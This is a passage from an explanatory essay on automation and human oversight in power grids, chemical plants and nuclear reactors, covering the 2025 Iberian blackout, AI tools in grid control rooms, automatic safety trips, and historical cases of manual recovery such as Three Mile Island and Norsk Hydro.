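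Automating one reactor is simple. A controller measures the voltage at the substation and connects the reactor if the voltage stays above a threshold for a set time. Coordinating dozens of them is harder. If every reactor switched in at once, the voltage could drop too far, and a badly chosen delay could make them switch in and out during oscillations like those earlier that day. Engineers can stagger the thresholds and test them in simulation. Operators would still be able to see which reactors had switched, override one that misbehaved and change the thresholds afterwards, so they would lose only a decision they had been unable to make in time.

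### Restarting the grid

After the collapse, the speed of machines was no longer an advantage. Most power stations need outside electricity to run the pumps and fans that start them, so restoration begins either from a live neighbouring grid or with a black start. In a black start, a station that can start alone energises a small area, called an "island". Operators add customers and generators to the island in small steps, keep its frequency steady, and then join it to other islands.

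Spain did both, working outwards from three areas while drawing power from France and Morocco. Several black starts failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria, Toledo and Andalucía, so operators re-energised these regions from neighbouring zones. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours.

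The people doing this work were poorly equipped for it. Grid operators' own telephones worked, but voice links failed at distribution companies and power stations. Some black-start units were hard to start, and renewable plants that operators could not control made the small islands unstable. The panel recommended realistic black-start and island tests every three years, joint training for grid companies and major users at least as often, and voice links that would work for 24 hours without public telecommunications networks.

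Restoration took hours partly because people were slow and partly because equipment failed, and the panel's account does not separate the two. But operators could see that a black start had failed and try another route, much as crews in Ukraine did on a smaller scale after hackers cut power there in 2015. Because the grid was already down, a failed attempt delayed restoration but didn't cause another blackout across the peninsula. Operators would have had no chance to correct a wrong action in the seconds before the collapse.

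The same investigation therefore supports automation for stopping a voltage cascade and better-prepared people for recovering from one. A company that automated its reactors would still need operators for the recovery.

### Where AI advises

The relays and load-shedding schemes in Spain follow fixed rules. Control rooms have mostly adopted AI for the slower tasks in the table, where people have time to check its output.

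The California Independent System Operator uses it to review requests for planned outages, in which a company takes a line or power station out of service for work. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, described this as a pilot in September 2025. By the following year it was in daily use, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. The operator receives more than 700 new requests a day from across much of the western United States, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Every night the software analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, comparing them with past outages and flagging anomalies. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

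Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the system, and reports how fast it is but not how many dangerous outages it misses. When someone at an industry panel asked about missed events, the answer was to compare AI with older methods and keep people as a backup. How well that backup works depends on how carefully reviewers check requests that the software has not flagged.

Alarms are another common use. EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, demonstrated an assistant that answers plain-English questions about alarms and has recently begun to suggest basic actions. EPRI claims its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations", meaning invented answers, but its slides include no test results to support this. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar tool that runs on a utility's own computers to assist operators and automate repetitive work.

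Laboratories and grid companies are also building AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) connects language models to conventional engineering software, so the model interprets a request and the software calculates the power flows. One task was to check whether the grid could survive the loss of any single component. On standard test grids, the system gave correct solutions with every language model tested. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe a comparable interface at RTE, the French grid operator, and want engineers to supervise the studies.

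Leaving the arithmetic to established software removes one source of error, but an agent can still study the wrong situation or use stale data, which makes even a precise result irrelevant. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) links new failures to the connections between language models, their tools and critical grid functions.

Slow advice can also affect the fastest control loops. EPRI's planning assistant is meant to include an agent that checks how relays work together and updates their settings. Spain's mis-set relays suggest that such a tool would be useful. Engineers would have days to review its proposals, but they would need to do so carefully, because the agent could repeat one mistake across hundreds of relays, which would then act on it in milliseconds.

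### Where AI acts

On some local distribution networks, AI already acts without waiting for approval. Stewart and colleagues' main example is Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart meter data to predict transformer failures and send out crews. Its system also automatically reroutes power and isolates problems, which has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost supply. In California, AI that detects a high risk of fire near a power line can trigger a shutdown of the line or a change in its protection settings.

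Stewart and colleagues are more cautious about the transmission grid. They rated the consequences of various AI systems going wrong or being attacked, and put autonomous grid control in the highest category. They also rated the consequences of doing without AI, since overworked people make mistakes too and the grid is becoming too complex for people to manage alone. They rated those consequences high for fault detection but only moderate for autonomous control. The ratings are the team's judgements and leave out how likely each failure is, but they suggest that utilities have more to gain from AI that finds faults than from AI that decides how to respond.

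They advise matching human oversight to the possible harm. A program that texts customers about outages can run by itself, while one that controls a transmission breaker should have human supervision. A utility should first run the AI alongside its operators without letting it act, then let it recommend actions for approval, and only later automate particular functions. They give the example of taking that last step once 99% of the recommendations prove correct. At that rate, a system that reviews 500 outages a night would still make five mistakes, which is tolerable if a person checks the results but too many if the system is opening breakers.

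They also want every system to have a manual override and to return control to operators, or to a simple rule-based backup, when the AI's confidence is low, much as an autopilot hands an aircraft back to its pilots. In the Spanish cascade, operators who received control at 12:32:57 would have had 22 seconds to understand what was happening and respond. For fast loops, only the rule-based backup makes sense, and the override is useful mainly for switching the AI off before or after an emergency.

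Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, offer another division of labour. Their controller adjusts an inverter, the electronics that connect a solar plant or battery to the grid, faster than a person could. The operator chooses a number, μ, that sets how much of the inverter's capacity to hold back for the next emergency. When the controller wants an output u above a soft limit L, it sends the command

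(u + μL) / (1 + μ)

Suppose the inverter can deliver at most 100 units, the soft limit is 80, and correcting the voltage would take 120. With μ = 0 the command is 120, so the inverter runs at its maximum of 100 with nothing in reserve. With μ = 3 the command is 90, which keeps 10 units in reserve but leaves the voltage further from its target. The controller makes each adjustment without approval, but a person decides how much voltage quality to give up for later resilience. The evidence comes from simulations of a single inverter, and the scheme relies on an operator who can judge how badly the equipment has degraded.

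People need to be able to find out afterwards why an AI acted as it did, whatever it is allowed to do. ENTSO-E's panel could reconstruct the Spanish cascade second by second and trace much of it to particular settings, which engineers can now correct. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not work out what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility could remove an AI controller after a blackout but would struggle to know what to fix.

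## Why do dangerous plants act without waiting for their operators?

Spain's relays disconnected power stations before anyone in a control room could intervene. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors also contain equipment that acts without waiting for people, and engineers trust it with processes that could kill many people. Most of this equipment is designed only to stop the process, so it is weaker support for running other services without operators than it may seem.

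### The layers of a chemical plant

Two liquids react in a steel vessel and give off heat, which a jacket of cold water carries away. If the cooling fails, the mixture warms up, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. Chemists call this a runaway reaction, and it can burst the vessel.

The ordinary control system holds the temperature near its set point by adjusting the cooling valve, usually with PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a method that Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces to 1922. If e is the gap between the actual temperature and the set point, the controller's output is

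u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

so it responds to the present error, to the error that has built up over time, and to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants to suit the vessel.

If the temperature keeps rising, an alarm alerts the operator, who might start a spare pump or find that someone has closed a valve upstream. Human judgement is most useful at this stage, because the operator can fix the cause and save the batch.

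The safety instrumented system comes next. It has its own temperature sensors, small computer and valves, so a fault that stops the ordinary controller from reading the temperature shouldn't affect it. When the temperature crosses a fixed limit, it cuts off the feed and turns the cooling fully on, whatever the cause and even if this ruins the batch. Engineers call this a trip.

An emergency shutdown covers more of the site than a trip does. It can isolate whole units and send flammable gas to a flare. Either a gas detector or a person pressing a button can start it. Many companies run it on the same equipment as the trips. If everything else fails, the pressure in the vessel forces open a relief valve, which needs no power or software.

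### Why the trip doesn't wait

Suppose the alarm sounds at 150°C, the system trips at 160°C and the vessel fails at 180°C. At 150°C the temperature is rising by 5 degrees a minute, and the rate doubles with every further 10 degrees. The time in minutes to go from temperature A to temperature B is then

t = (10 / (5 ln 2)) × (2^(−(A−150)/10) − 2^(−(B−150)/10))

This gives the operator 87 seconds between the alarm and the trip to save the batch, and leaves another 65 seconds before the vessel fails. If the trip then needed approval, the operator would have less than 65 seconds to give it, because the valves and cooling take time to work. Control-room operators usually need longer than that to respond.

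Operators may also hesitate because a shutdown can halt production for a day, or because they suspect a faulty sensor and want another reading. They can misread the situation too, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically.

Designers therefore usually make stopping the default. An electric current holds the feed valve open against a spring, and the trip cuts the current so that the spring closes the valve. A broken wire has the same effect, the reverse of what happens with a fire pump. Operators can normally start a shutdown themselves, and someone usually has to reset the system by hand before the plant can restart.

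False trips are a nuisance, so many plants use three sensors and trip when two agree. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing an emergency, a single sensor will miss one in 100. Two out of three will miss it with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. The same arithmetic applies to false readings. It assumes that the sensors fail independently, which they won't if one technician has miscalibrated all three.

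The trip also depends on people between emergencies. A shut-off valve that stays open for years can stick without anyone noticing, so technicians test it. If a fraction λ of such valves stick each year and the tests are T years apart, the chance that a valve is stuck when the plant needs it is about λT/2. With λ = 0.02, that is 1% with a test every year and 5% with a test every five years. A pandemic that kept technicians away would gradually make the trip less reliable, even though no operator takes part in it.

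### Reactors that cool themselves

Stopping a nuclear reactor takes longer than stopping a chemical reaction, although the chain reaction itself ends within seconds once control rods, which absorb neutrons, enter the core. In many designs electromagnets hold the rods up, and gravity pulls them in if the current fails. In most power reactors the chain reaction also slows as the fuel heats up, because hotter uranium captures more neutrons without splitting.

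But the radioactive fragments left by earlier fission keep giving off heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically, then melted after the tsunami had disabled their cooling. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a share of full power, is

P/P₀ = 0.066 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The table applies it to a large and a very small reactor after a year of operation.

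| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Large reactor (3,400 MW of heat) | Microreactor (10 MW of heat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 217 MW | 640 kW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 37 MW | 110 kW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 16 MW | 47 kW |
| 3 days | 0.34% | 11 MW | 34 kW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 5 MW | 14 kW |

Older plants remove this heat with pumps, which need electricity. Passive designs use gravity, evaporation and the tendency of hot fluids to rise. Westinghouse designed its AP1000, a large reactor now running in China and the United States, to need no operator action and no alternating-current power for 72 hours after an accident. Valves open when they lose their control signal. Hot water rises from the core into a heat exchanger inside a tank of cold water, cools, and sinks back. When the water in the tank boils, the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel and runs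 down. Water from a tank on the roof wets the outside of the vessel, and evaporation carries the heat into the air.

The 72 hours depend largely on the size of the roof tank. After three days the core still gives off enough heat to boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour, so people have to refill the tank. Smaller reactors are easier to cool because they produce less heat and have more surface area per unit of heat. NuScale, which designs small reactors that sit in a pool, claims they can cool themselves indefinitely without operators, power or extra water. By the time the pool has boiled away, air can carry off the remaining heat. Both companies' claims are based on calculations and test rigs, and cover only the accidents the designers considered.

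### Stopping and carrying on

A chemical trip or a passive cooling system brings a plant to a safe stop without people in the loop. Evidence that this works is poor evidence for automation meant to keep a system running without them, although both kinds of system can accurately be described as needing "no operator".

Engineers can work out the safe state of a vessel years in advance, because it is much the same whether a pump has failed or a pipe is blocked. They can test the trip by feeding it a false temperature and checking that the valve closes. A system that keeps running through a fault needs a different response for each cause, including causes its designers never thought of, and engineers have no comparable way to test its response to those.

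A controller that acts continuously also has to be far more reliable per decision than a trip that acts once a decade, because it has many more chances to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a vessel overheats once in ten years and the trip fails one time in 100. The vessel will overheat without a working trip about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that a controller keeps a plant running by making one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, and that one in a million is dangerously wrong. It will make a dangerous decision about once every two years.

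Mistakes are also easier to find after a stop. An unnecessary trip annoys the owner and brings an engineer to check the sensor, whereas a waterworks that keeps running with the wrong dose of chlorine may show no sign of trouble. After a trip, people usually have time to find out what happened. The AP1000's 72 hours are how long they can leave the reactor alone once it has stopped.

Ordinary PID controllers have run by themselves successfully for a century, but with operators to take over in unusual conditions and trips to stop the process. That record doesn't show how they would perform through a long disturbance without operators.

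Shutdowns can also do harm, as Spain's disconnections did, and shutting down a chemical unit stresses its equipment. When people depend on a service to stay alive, there may be no safe way to stop it, so its designers can learn little from the evidence on automatic shutdowns.

### Thirty-five days with an AI at the valves

AI has recently taken over a loop of the second kind. For 35 days from 17 January 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, control part of a Japanese plant. It ran a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. The two substances boiled at similar temperatures, and rain or snow could upset the process. Conventional controllers couldn't manage it, so operators had been setting the valves by their own judgment, day and night.

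The AI had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. It learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then compared its choices with past operating records, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Finally, before connecting it to the valves, they fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

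Yokogawa reports that all the product met the shipping standard and that "basically, no human intervention was required". People still monitored the column, so they were on the loop. For safety, the plant relied on its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, its other safety functions, and a plan for AI malfunctions. The AI took over the operators' routine adjustments but did not replace the older equipment that stops the plant.

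This was a good way to introduce an AI controller, but it limits what we can conclude from the test. If a system runs for n days without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n per day, at 95% confidence. Even 35 days without a serious failure would be compatible with one every 12 days on average. The companies' announcement doesn't say how many times interlocks activated or operators made manual corrections, and it gives no figures for the same column under human control.

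The AI then stayed in control for almost a year, according to Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI*, and the plant, by then under a new owner, formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa's later article, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes AI control as normal practice there. A year without failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one serious failure every four months. A year is enough to show that the AI is useful, but it is far too short to justify removing the trips.

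JSR's production manager argued for the project on the grounds that the people who keep plants safe are ageing and there are too few replacements. The AI makes the column less dependent on experienced staff during normal operation. But experienced staff also judged whether the AI was ready, and the next project will need someone who can do the same.

### Running a reactor from somewhere else

Some companies want to put small reactors at mines or in isolated towns, where a full crew could cost more than the site can support. *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* (Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the US Department of Energy, sorts the possible arrangements for remote operation into five classes. Each class includes the powers of the ones before it.

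| Class | What a distant control centre can do | Example | Prospects under US security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch only | Receive plant data over a one-way link | Already in use |
| 2 | Send commands from an approved list | Ask for 80%, 90% or 100% power | Possible |
| 3 | Control equipment that doesn't affect safety | Start a circulating-water pump | Possible |
| 4 | Control equipment that affects safety indirectly | Move control rods to change power | Difficult, perhaps infeasible |
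| 5 | Control the main safety systems | Operate emergency core cooling | Difficult, perhaps infeasible |

In class 2, the reactor's own control system checks each command against current conditions before carrying it out. An intruder who took over the distant centre could ask for 80% power but couldn't invent a new command. In the first three classes, the reactor can stay safe without the centre, so losing the link would not by itself endanger it.

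The control rod in class 4 is used both to stop the reactor and to control it while it runs. Oncken and colleagues note that in designs with an electromagnetic clutch, releasing the rod to shut down the reactor is often a safety function, while moving it to adjust the power is not. A designer can let the rod release without an operator without having shown that software should manage the adjustments.

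Remote control wouldn't remove everyone from the site either. Oncken and colleagues assumed security rules that require at least ten armed responders at a reactor at all times. They also point out that an autonomous controller counts as remote operation if it relies on computers elsewhere, so a reactor run by AI in a distant data centre would face the same restrictions as one run by people there.

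US licensing rules have begun to allow for such plants. Part 53, an optional set of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The rules create a category for plants that meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with an accident. The law firm Perkins Coie says that operators of these plants come under a general licence instead of each needing an individual one.

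In May 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a further proposal, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. *Proposed Part 57* says applicants could include designs and programmes for remote or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. A presidential order required a final rule by 23 November.

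The new rules treat changes in power more cautiously than shutdowns. Older rules forbid reactors from changing their output automatically in response to outside signals, a practice called load following. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 allows load following if the owner has measures to keep demand for power from compromising safety. Part 57 would do the same. These measures could be automatic controls, automatic protection, or a qualified person who monitors continuously and can intervene immediately.

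The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes to let operators depart from the licence conditions in an emergency, even where the design makes operators unnecessary for safety, because the NRC "cannot predict every possible scenario". The reason is sensible, but authority alone won't help an operator who has no means of acting. Someone overseeing a class 2 reactor from far away can send only the commands on the list. An emergency that nobody foresaw may need a command that isn't there, and people at the reactor would then have to act instead.

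### Attacks that outrun the defenders

Reactor designers limit remote commands partly because hackers could send them. Some security specialists think hackers have also become too fast for human defenders. In CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained*, Scott Orton, chief executive of the security company Owl Cyber Defense, describes an AI-driven attack that manipulates a waterworks' valves and pumps within milliseconds. Human defenders might take hours to notice the pattern, while an automatic defence could isolate the affected part of the network in seconds. Orton concludes that people should set strategy and leave the immediate response to machines, within strict limits that people define.

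The argument is convincing for the computer network, where malicious software can spread before an analyst opens the first alert, but weaker for the plant. An attacker can send a command in a millisecond, but a large valve may take a minute to close and a reservoir hours to drain. Some physical damage happens quickly, such as damage from a pressure surge in a pipe, but simple local protection can deal with much of it without having to detect an attack.

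An automatic shutdown system must be hard for attackers to reach. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reprogrammed controllers in its safety instrumented system. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, as they were designed to, which exposed the intrusion. A more careful attacker might have disabled the automatic shutdown without triggering it.

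In *Self-Healing by design*, Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, go further than isolation. They want systems to repair themselves during an attack. Their software monitors a system's health and, when that health crosses a boundary, takes an action the owner has approved in advance. One action is to shut down a program and restart it from a clean copy, which removes malicious code from memory even if nobody has detected it.

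Finner and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy. At the low level, the software mainly keeps logs and takes no action that could interfere with operations. At the medium level, it may make some limited changes on its own but must ask a person before making several others. At the high level, it makes high-stakes decisions alone and can rewrite the rules for its own responses. They suggest starting at the low level and raising it as the system gets better at judging its situation, with the final level depending on how much risk the owner accepts.

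A fast defence can cause the outage it should prevent. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals without any attacker being involved. False alarms could do similar damage on a smaller scale. If a defence system checks 100,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in a million, it will cut off a healthy part of the plant about 36 times a year, while a serious attack may come once in several years. An intruder who understands the system could also fake the signs of an attack to make the defence shut the plant down.

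Checking the plant's physical behaviour before acting would reduce these errors. Idaho National Laboratory's *Resilient Control & Instrumentation Systems* describes research that combines network warnings with physical signs of tampering, to give people fewer false alarms and automatic defences better evidence to act on. If the network looks compromised but flows and pressures are normal, the defence can cut the outside connection and leave the local controllers running. An operator can restore the connection later with little disruption.

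Finner and colleagues accept that overreaction can do harm, and say a ship may need to keep a probably compromised radar running because losing it would be worse. They illustrate their design with a program for steering a vehicle, which has a main display and a simpler backup. Before restarting the main display, the program would switch to the backup and show a countdown that the user can postpone, but not indefinitely. They give no measurements of how the design performs under attack. At an unattended pumping station, nobody would be there to postpone the restart, so it would go ahead even during a flood.

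## Can people still rescue a system that normally runs without them?

A company that automates a control loop usually keeps people in reserve in case the automation fails or has to be switched off. This plan depends on manual fallback, the practised ability of people to run a system without its usual automation. People have restored electricity, kept factories running and cooled damaged reactors in some well-documented emergencies, but in another they ruined a reactor that the automatic equipment would probably have saved.

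### Locked out of the controls

At about 15:30 on 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers. Hackers had taken over the workstations. They attacked three regional companies within half an hour and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the attacks affected over 50 substations.

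The hackers had also prepared to slow the recovery. They corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control centres to the substations, so operators who regained their workstations still couldn't close the breakers remotely. They also erased computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with calls.

The remote controls no longer worked, so the companies relied almost entirely on staff who went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Every customer had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. More than two months later, staff were still operating the substations by hand. They could do this because the breakers still had hand controls and the companies had enough staff to reach them.

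After the cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid, crews restored power by hand, but SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which SANS wrote with E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing security information, suggests that the Ukrainian companies made attractive targets because so many of their breakers could be opened remotely. The report also rates the outage as small by national standards, so the recovery doesn't show that crews could restart a whole country's grid by hand.

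On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers accidentally locked themselves out of the company's network. During routine maintenance, they issued a command to measure spare capacity on the network that links Facebook's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. An automatic check should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's name servers, which direct other computers to its services, then withdrew from the internet because they could no longer reach a data centre. That response is sensible when one site has a bad connection, but every site did it at once, which made Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp unreachable for about six hours.

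Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, described the recovery in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). The engineers' normal and backup connections had both failed, and many of their repair tools depended on the unreachable name servers. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed their entry and their work on the routers, which were designed to resist tampering even by someone with physical access. The engineers then restored services gradually, because a sudden surge in demand could have overloaded the electrical systems. They had practised this in drills that simulated the loss of a data centre or a whole region, but they had never simulated losing the entire network.

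The two outages lasted about equally long, although only the Ukrainian one involved an attacker erasing computers. The repairs were too different to compare their speed fairly, but they show why access matters. Ukrainian crews could close a breaker without the network they were replacing. Facebook's engineers needed the broken network to repair it until they got into the buildings. Janardhan thought the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare mistake. A water company might reasonably choose differently, because its customers can't wait as long.

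### Working from paper

On 19 March 2019, Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, was hit by ransomware, software that encrypts files so that criminals can charge for unlocking them. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that after two hours, a worker in Hungary realised what was happening, followed a written procedure and took the company's entire network offline. By then the attack had disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

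Meanwhile, staff worked with pen and paper. Executives wrote warning signs by hand, photographed them and texted the pictures to plant managers, who had them printed at local shops. Retired employees who remembered the old paper system volunteered to come back, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019). Microsoft, which published the article, helped with the recovery.

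The fallback worked much better in some parts of the company than in others. Two days after the attack, Norsk Hydro said that its energy, alumina and smelting businesses were producing normally, although the smelters needed more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes, was running at about half its capacity. A week later, Extruded Solutions was approaching normal production and the company's other four businesses were running at normal speed with manual workarounds, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019). Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* puts the total cost at about 800 million kroner.

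This difference probably arises because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its workers can carry on without the office computers. A plant that makes shapes to order needs each customer's instructions, so knowing how to run the machines by hand was not enough if those instructions were on an encrypted server. Staff at one such plant in Norway had to search through paper files to find them.

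### Two nuclear plants

All four reactors at Fukushima Daini, a nuclear plant about 10 km south of Fukushima Daiichi, shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The tsunami then flooded the pumps that removed decay heat from three of them. The operators could still inject water into the reactors, which kept the fuel covered but did not remove the heat from the plant. They had a few days to restore proper cooling.

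The plant's superintendent, Masuda (2014), describes in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response* how staff inspected the damage around midnight, in the dark, among debris and open holes, with tsunami warnings still in force. They chose to repair the pumps they could restore soonest. Replacement motors arrived by military cargo plane and by lorry. On 13 March about 200 people laid 9 km of heavy cable to connect the pumps to working power supplies, a job that normally takes 20 people more than a month. All four reactors were safely cold at 7:15 on 15 March, about 88 hours after the tsunami.

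Daini still had outside power, which was a great advantage over Daiichi. According to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, one of its four outside lines was down for maintenance and the earthquake had knocked out two, but the last still worked. The operators could therefore read their instruments and follow what was happening in the reactors. At Daiichi, according to TEPCO, which owned both plants, the tsunami knocked out all alternating-current power at the operating reactors, and battery power as well. Three of those reactors melted down, although the people there were no less determined.

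Daini also had plenty of people. The earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon, and about 500 staff took part in the response. Nearly all the off-duty operators came in, while the maintenance contractors couldn't reach the site. A remotely operated reactor with ten guards would have nobody to lay the cable, though a very small reactor would also have far less heat to remove. The staff had no one to relieve them, most did not see their families until April, and doctors later diagnosed more than 100 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

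At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators had working pumps, electricity and hand controls but could not save the reactor. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

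Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. The operators soon cut back the flow because a gauge showed water rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. The reactor was actually losing water, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing what remained into the tank. More than a hundred alarms were going off. After two hours and 22 minutes, a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve, and the crew closed a backup valve behind it. About half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling running.

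People also ended the accident, by restoring steady cooling that evening, nearly 16 hours after it began. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there also mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote a warning about the mistake, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

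### What the rescuers needed

| Case | Time available | What people knew | Relevant practice | Hand controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Hours, with customers already cut off | Which breakers had opened, though their screens soon failed | Staff could switch substations by hand | At the substations |
| Norsk Hydro | Days, at growing cost | That ransomware had hit them, but not always what customers had ordered | Some staff and retirees knew the paper system | On many machines |
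| Fukushima Daini | A few days | The state of the reactors | General skills, but no drill for this job | Enough working equipment to rebuild the cooling |
| Three Mile Island | About two hours | The wrong position of a vital valve | Training for a different problem | In the control room |
| Facebook | Hours, with users already cut off | The cause, but with many tools missing | Drills for smaller outages | Only inside the data centres |

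Manual controls achieve little when people misunderstand what is wrong, as happened at Three Mile Island. Practice helped Facebook, but it did harm at Three Mile Island because the operators applied a rule they had learned for a different fault. Workers at Fukushima Daini laid 9 km of cable in a day without having rehearsed it, so broad competence and spare people can sometimes replace a drill.

The time people have to act may matter most. The recoveries in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro, Daini and Facebook took hours or days, as did restoring power in Spain and Portugal in 2025. In each case, the situation stayed stable enough for people to try something, see whether it worked and try again. Even the operators at Davis-Besse needed about 20 minutes to find the open valve. None of these cases suggests that people could take over from a failed controller in a loop that goes out of control within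 a minute.

Famous cases also can't show how often people succeed. Suppose operators rescue 900 of every 1,000 failing systems and make the other 100 worse. If investigators write up one rescue in a hundred and half of the disasters, readers will find nine rescues and 50 disasters, and may conclude that operators fail most of the time. If investigators favored heroic stories instead, readers would overestimate how often operators succeed. The cases can show what a rescue requires, but a company has to test its own staff to learn how often they would succeed.

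### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why rescues may become harder as automation improves. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, yet leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Since automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, the operator needs more skill than before and has fewer chances to acquire it.

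Operators who stop running a process themselves lose manual skill, so someone who once brought a temperature smoothly to its target may now overshoot it. They also forget how to diagnose faults. Even an expert needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge described operators who came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant before taking charge, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

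Automation can also hide a fault until late. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, a controller will keep opening its valve wider to hold the temperature steady. The operator sees a normal temperature until the valve can open no further, and then has to take over a plant with no spare cooling. Watching the display more closely isn't a dependable remedy, because research cited by Bainbridge showed that even motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

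Operators may get very little practice at rescuing a reliable controller. If it needs rescuing once every five years and six crews share the shifts, each crew can expect one rescue in 30 years. If the failures come at random, more than a third of operators will work for 30 years without handling one. A controller ten times more reliable would have fewer emergencies, but nearly all the operators who faced one would be doing so for the first time.

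Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or using simulators where that would be unsafe, though operators can't rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. She also thought that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had learned by running them manually. Norsk Hydro's retirees are an example, and a company can call on such people only while they are alive and remember the work.

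### How fast do skills fade?

*Ironies of Automation* made its argument without an experiment, but researchers have since tested parts of it. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. On this evidence, an AI that sorts a grid operator's alarms should harm the operator's readiness less than one that selects the response.

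The trade-off may be weaker among trained professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning reported finding no such trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Different skills also fade at different rates. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' ability to scan instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A drill that tests only whether operators can work the controls would miss those weaknesses, which are closer to what went wrong at Three Mile Island.

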